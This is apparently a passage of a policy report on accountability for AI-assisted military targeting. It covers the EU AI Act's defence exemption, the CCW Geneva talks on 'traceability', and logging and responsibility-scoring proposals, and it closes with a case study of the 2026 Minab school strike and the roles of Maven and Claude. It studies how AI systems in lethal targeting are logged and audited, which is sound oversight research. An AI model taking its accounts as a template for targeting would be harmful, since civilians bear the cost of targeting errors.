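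The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who makes or operates them. Its record-keeping rules therefore cover police who use AI to search a crowd for a suspect, but not an army that uses it to search a town for a target. EU legislators argued that national security is the responsibility of member states under the EU treaties, and that international law is the more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. International law contains no logging duty, however, which weakens the second argument.

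American officials defended voluntary norms on other grounds. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, the non-binding approach gives armed forces flexibility and implies that existing law already regulates military AI adequately. Voluntary texts can also attract states that would never join a treaty, and the Pentagon made some of its principles binding on its staff through an internal order. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the first version of the Political Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", because she saw it as an attempt to prevent a treaty.

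Events since 2025 support the campaigners' argument about durability, because the declaration's working groups stopped meeting. States can also leave treaties, and five European states announced in 2025 that they would leave the one banning anti-personnel mines. But they had to give six months' notice and fully explain their reasons, whereas no government had to explain why the declaration's meetings had ended.

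### The Geneva negotiations

The 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña produced only another voluntary text, which the United States did not support. The main chance of a stronger agreement was in Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument by consensus.

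Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. The draft does not require record-keeping or name an outside investigator. It also covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it would not cover the detector in the invented strike, which waits for an operator's approval.

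A later draft included the word "traceable", and states disagreed considerably about it at the experts' last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the British delegate saying that the term generally refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, data and decision logic, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. She said Britain preferred to speak only of explainability. The chair's next draft dropped "explainable" and kept "traceable".

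The United Nations transcript shows that the following day the American delegate said he would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph, though he was willing to work on its concepts if others insisted. He wanted a clearer link between such measures and compliance with the law of war. Israel backed deletion and also objected to the word "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard it set. Pakistan's delegate could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability, and Ireland, Austria, Switzerland and several others wanted to keep the concept. The chair put the passage aside for further work, and even the contested draft said only that states "should" make their systems traceable.

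Britain and Israel raised a valid concern about the wording. A state could satisfy the British definition with excellent engineering files and no record of what the operator did. But a vague term should be defined, and that same afternoon a researcher from Nottingham University had proposed defining it as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told the parties, according to another United Nations transcript. Agreement was easier because the report was not binding. Denmark said it could accept the draft partly because it was not treaty text. Turkey said on the final day that the elements created no new obligations and did not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to that day's United Nations transcript. That understanding would exclude much of what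 an external auditor would want to examine.

Many governments wanted to go further. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating on the basis of the elements grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. In November, halfway through the convention's review conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported still more support for a binding instrument.

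The conference works by consensus, however, so any of the 128 parties could block a decision. On 21 November they agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate", and Washington had wanted five years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. The UN secretary-general had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026.

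### Records for outside investigators

The simplest remedy proposed in Geneva was a one-sentence addition to the draft's paragraph on investigations. Utrecht University's delegation observed in September that traceability was perhaps the concept least represented in the draft, and proposed adding that "States should retain records such as operational logs" in enough detail to let them recount and review how a weapon had functioned. This would fill the gap in decision records found throughout the official principles. It would not give anyone else access to the logs, because states would again be the reviewers.

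In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for outsiders to check records of attacks without making secrets public. Armed forces would keep sealed records of each attack and deposit their hashes with a treaty organisation, which could ask to see the records after a suspicious incident. A state could still refuse, but other governments would know that it had. Deeks looks instead to domestic law, suggesting that Congress adapt the American covert action statute, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and notify the intelligence committees. Under a similar rule for high-risk AI, legislators would learn that a system exists, and there would be a record of who decided to use it.

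None of these proposals would sort out who contributed what. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, designed a record for that purpose, with factories and robot fleets in mind. Every participant, human or machine, signs each message, cites the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it is meant to have. After an accident, the software discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then asks which of the remaining ones made a difference, and reruns the events without them to check. Each cause gets a degree of responsibility

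ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|),

where X is the smallest set of messages that has to change to avert the harm, and W is the set of other messages that the test has to hold fixed. If two analysts independently send alerts and either would have triggered a strike, both alerts must change, so each analyst scores 1/2. The scores are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

In the bakery-van case, the strike would not have happened without both the officer's clearance of the detector and the operator's approval, so both people score 1. To separate them, Du and Chen add a legal test, under which a participant is culpable only if he also breached a duty registered beforehand. In their experiments, the method cut the error in assigning responsibility to about a third for teams of language models solving arithmetic problems. It also recovered the responsibility they had planted in scenarios based on robot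 accidents, but they did not test it on weapons.

The method's assumptions would be hard to meet in war. Exact reruns need a preserved model and a controlled computing environment, which a vendor's remote servers may not provide. The method does not capture influences outside the recorded channel, such as a shouted order or a labelling instruction given six years earlier, unless someone adds them to the record. Participants must also keep control of their signing keys, even if the enemy captures a unit's equipment.

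Culpability depends mostly on which duties are registered. If the army's rules require operators to watch the live video before approving a target, and the video would have shown a bakery van, the operator is culpable. If no rule forbids using a detector on terrain where nobody has tested it, the officer who cleared it is not culpable, even though he scores the same 1. The army could avoid that result by writing a duty for the officer too, but the armed forces currently decide for themselves whether to do so.

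## The disputed points tested on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

A missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. Unlike the investigator of the invented bakery-van strike, nobody outside the US government has been able to read every record of the attack. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to reporters on condition of anonymity.

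The physical facts are better established. Weapons specialists identified fragments in photographs from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Several witnesses described two missiles, while an Iranian education official counted three. Airwars puts the dead at 157 to 168, at least 123 of them children, and has published nearly all the names. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, and Iranian authorities told The New York Times at least 175, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official count to 156, including an unborn child. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*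 (2026).

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US operations in the Middle East as head of Central Command (CENTCOM), told a House committee in May only that the incident "correlated with a US strike". President Trump said in late June, "I don't think it was us."

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Air Force Times. They planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-assisted intelligence and targeting platform, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Published descriptions of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day. According to Futurism, unnamed sources told The New York Times that Claude helps to "identify points of interest". Other reports say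 it summarises documents. *AI in Iran* (2026), from the defence consultancy Forecast International, judged one published depiction of Claude's role inaccurate.

### Accounts of the cause, March to October 2026

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that, according to people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, had given CENTCOM data that coded the building as military. They said CENTCOM officers had derived the strike coordinates from this outdated data. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Investigators were also examining whether AI was to blame, though officials told the paper that the bombing was "human error" regardless of what the investigators found.

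On 18 March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further, relying mostly on unnamed former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They said planners had probably chosen the Minab compound in advance, as a "deliberate target", from a list that people had compiled over decades. AI in American targeting mainly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school.

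The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary. An unnamed US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2 July 2026). Officials told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

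In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased internal review, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives the fullest summary, though it appeared in a partisan newsletter and its headline overstates the findings. Bloomberg's sources blamed old intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. They said Maven had included the school site among its recommended targets and some CENTCOM personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. They still traced the mistake to old data, as the March explanation had, but added reasons why nobody caught it.

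On 15 October, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that senior officials planned to delay publishing the inquiry until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

### The records that existed

There was plenty of evidence that the building was a school. Satellite images show that it gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had a website with photographs of its pupils, and Reuters found it in a local business listing. The US government also had the analyst's note.

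The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. An image from about 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the playground, which suggests that the "military" label was older than the imagery. If the reported age is right, newer images alone might not have saved the school, because someone still had to look at them and question the label.

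The Pentagon has not said whether anyone kept a full decision log for the strike. The finding that staff trusted Maven too much may rest largely on the memories of service members involved in the strike, whom investigators interviewed. Investigators could test that finding with a log that showed how long a reviewer kept the Minab entry open and which images the reviewer viewed.

### A correction that never reached the target list

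The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. An analyst could therefore record a correct observation in one system while the error remained in the one planners used.

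Repeated checks did not correct the error. In a letter of 24 July to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Office of Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst's warning, and asked what procedures exist for reporting such concerns. A reviewer can catch this sort of error only by consulting something besides the target entry itself. A retirement date on each target record, like the one the Defense Innovation Board proposed for datasets, could have automatically sent the Minab entry back to an analyst.

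Other safeguards were missing or weak. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, a former official at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and one of the few people to speak on the record, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date and that Hegseth's cuts had stopped updates to it. CENTCOM's own civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, by Cooper's account in The Intercept (2026). According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site before the strike. It is also unclear whether CENTCOM used "target vetting", an optional check in American doctrine on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

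The official promises therefore do not cover the Minab failure. Under the American principle of 2020 and the Political Declaration, data sources should be auditable, and a reviewer could have audited each of these databases and found its records in order. Neither text requires a correction in one database to reach the others.

### What Maven and Claude contributed

An earlier case gives little reason to expect the records to separate the software's contribution from the staff's. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. CENTCOM's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped to find the targets. Two years later, reporters working on Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) asked CENTCOM about al-Rawi's death.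 A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

Investigators could test Maven's role in the Minab strike by running the February version on the target data as it stood, and then again with the school correctly labelled. If the site disappeared from the recommendations, Maven had simply passed on the database's mistake. They could also check whether planners had put the compound on the first day's list before Maven recommended it. If so, the software may have changed little except the pace. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report, Palantir has since added a function to "re-review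 underlying intelligence" and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. Investigators will therefore need a preserved copy of the old version to run the comparison.

Maven's published accuracy figures have limited relevance to the Minab strike because they measure how well it recognises objects in images. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84%. The DIA had already classified the building at Minab, so the mistake could have happened without any failure of image recognition.

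Claude's contribution is even harder to establish. If it summarised the file on the compound, it might have repeated the military label and left out the date of the evidence, which would have made an old judgement look current. It might also have had nothing to do with this target. Ruling out either possibility would require the documents Claude received and the text it produced.

Anthropic cannot settle the matter. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. Amnesty International USA understood him to mean that he did not know whether, or how, the software had helped to select targets in Iran, and accused him of shifting blame to the unnamed person who made the final decision. A company whose model runs on a customer's classified network often cannot see the questions or the answers. It can still test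 the model's general behaviour, for example by checking how often the model drops dates from summaries, and it can supply the exact version for a rerun. Anthropic would need operational logs to audit a strike, but giving them to a private company would create the security problem that keeps audits inside the armed forces. Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were also bad. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

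Palantir's platform brought the data together, so the company presumably knows more about how the parts fitted together. It told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements may be true, but Palantir has an interest in the outcome, and suppliers are better placed to give evidence to an audit than to conduct one.

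### Who could read the file

After the Minab strike, many cleared reviewers could not see all the evidence, according to CNN's unnamed sources, although the best argument for internal audit is that such reviewers can see everything. The first two stages of the standard damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible, as Cohen reported for CNN. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An official said CENTCOM had "locked down" the investigation, and only a few selected officers could read the interviews, although commanders were still launching strikes based on the same kind of data.

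CNN's sources gave two explanations. One said the DIA could not carry out its review while an independent investigation was under way. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities and the agency's director lost his job. The first could reasonably explain a delay of a few weeks, but a general from outside CENTCOM had submitted his findings in April. CENTCOM, which had planned the strike and commissioned the investigation, then kept the findings for further review. An official told CNN that the mistakes went back years and needed more study.

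Congress had not received the findings by mid-July. In a letter of 13 July, Office of Senator Schiff (2026) asked for the complete investigation within a week, along with an unclassified version for the public. In June, Associated Press (2026) had reported that senators' draft of the annual defence bill would withhold much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he handed over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including this one. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said that Congress had received too little information.

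After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its operations in less than a month. It has been slower to do so over Minab. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the Minab mistake had happened. If so, the Pentagon's silence about Minab is not due to missing records or an opaque model.

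### Old data or too little time

On one reading, Minab was mainly a failure of data provenance. The wrong label predated the war by years, and the building stayed on the target list through several reviews done without the pressure of a first-day assault. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the site if they had known it was a school. Lawfare likewise argues that the problem was a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

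Supporters of the other reading say that AI made it possible to act on bad data faster than people could check it. According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag stale intelligence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook a school for a base, because AI can amplify existing failures and make them routine.

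Israel's war in Gaza offers an earlier and more extreme example. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that at one stage marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". The officers said the main check was whether the person was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. According to the testimony, software produced the suspicion in Gaza, whereas at Minab it came from an old file, but in both accounts the human reviewer added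 little.

The provenance explanation has better support, because every detailed account mentions the outdated label and satellite images independently confirm that the site had changed. The claim about overreliance depends on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. But the outdated label could lead to a strike only if someone acted on it, and the pace of the campaign may explain why the last checks failed.

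Checking was still possible at this pace. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare a listed building with a recent image and search the internet for its address. A thousand targets would take about 333 hours, which seven desks staffed around the clock could finish in two days. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Five desks could keep up with that average of about 340 a day. Real vetting takes longer for many targets, but this check would probably have shown that the building was a school. The United States could afford the analysts, so the missing checks look more like a choice about staffing and priorities than an unavoidable effect of AI.

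### Precaution and intent

Lawyers can judge whether the attack was lawful without choosing between the two readings. Human Rights Watch pointed out in March that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Amnesty International (2026) concluded on 18 March that the United States had broken the law by failing to take all feasible precautions. The school had a website and its playground was visible from space, so it would be hard to argue that verification was not feasible. Cooper told Congress that the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard base, but experts told The Washington Post that such a location does not make a school a lawful target.

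The United Nations mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking a civilian object. A war crime is harder to establish because every detailed account describes a mistake, and the US military argued after the Kunduz strike that a war crime requires intent. But the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted in the case of General Stanislav Galić that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

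If a court took that approach, the warnings CNN reported would matter more than anything Maven did. A commander who did not know the data was old made a mistake, but one who read a warning and went ahead to save time may have been reckless. Prosecutors would need to know who received the warnings, when, and whether they mentioned Minab.
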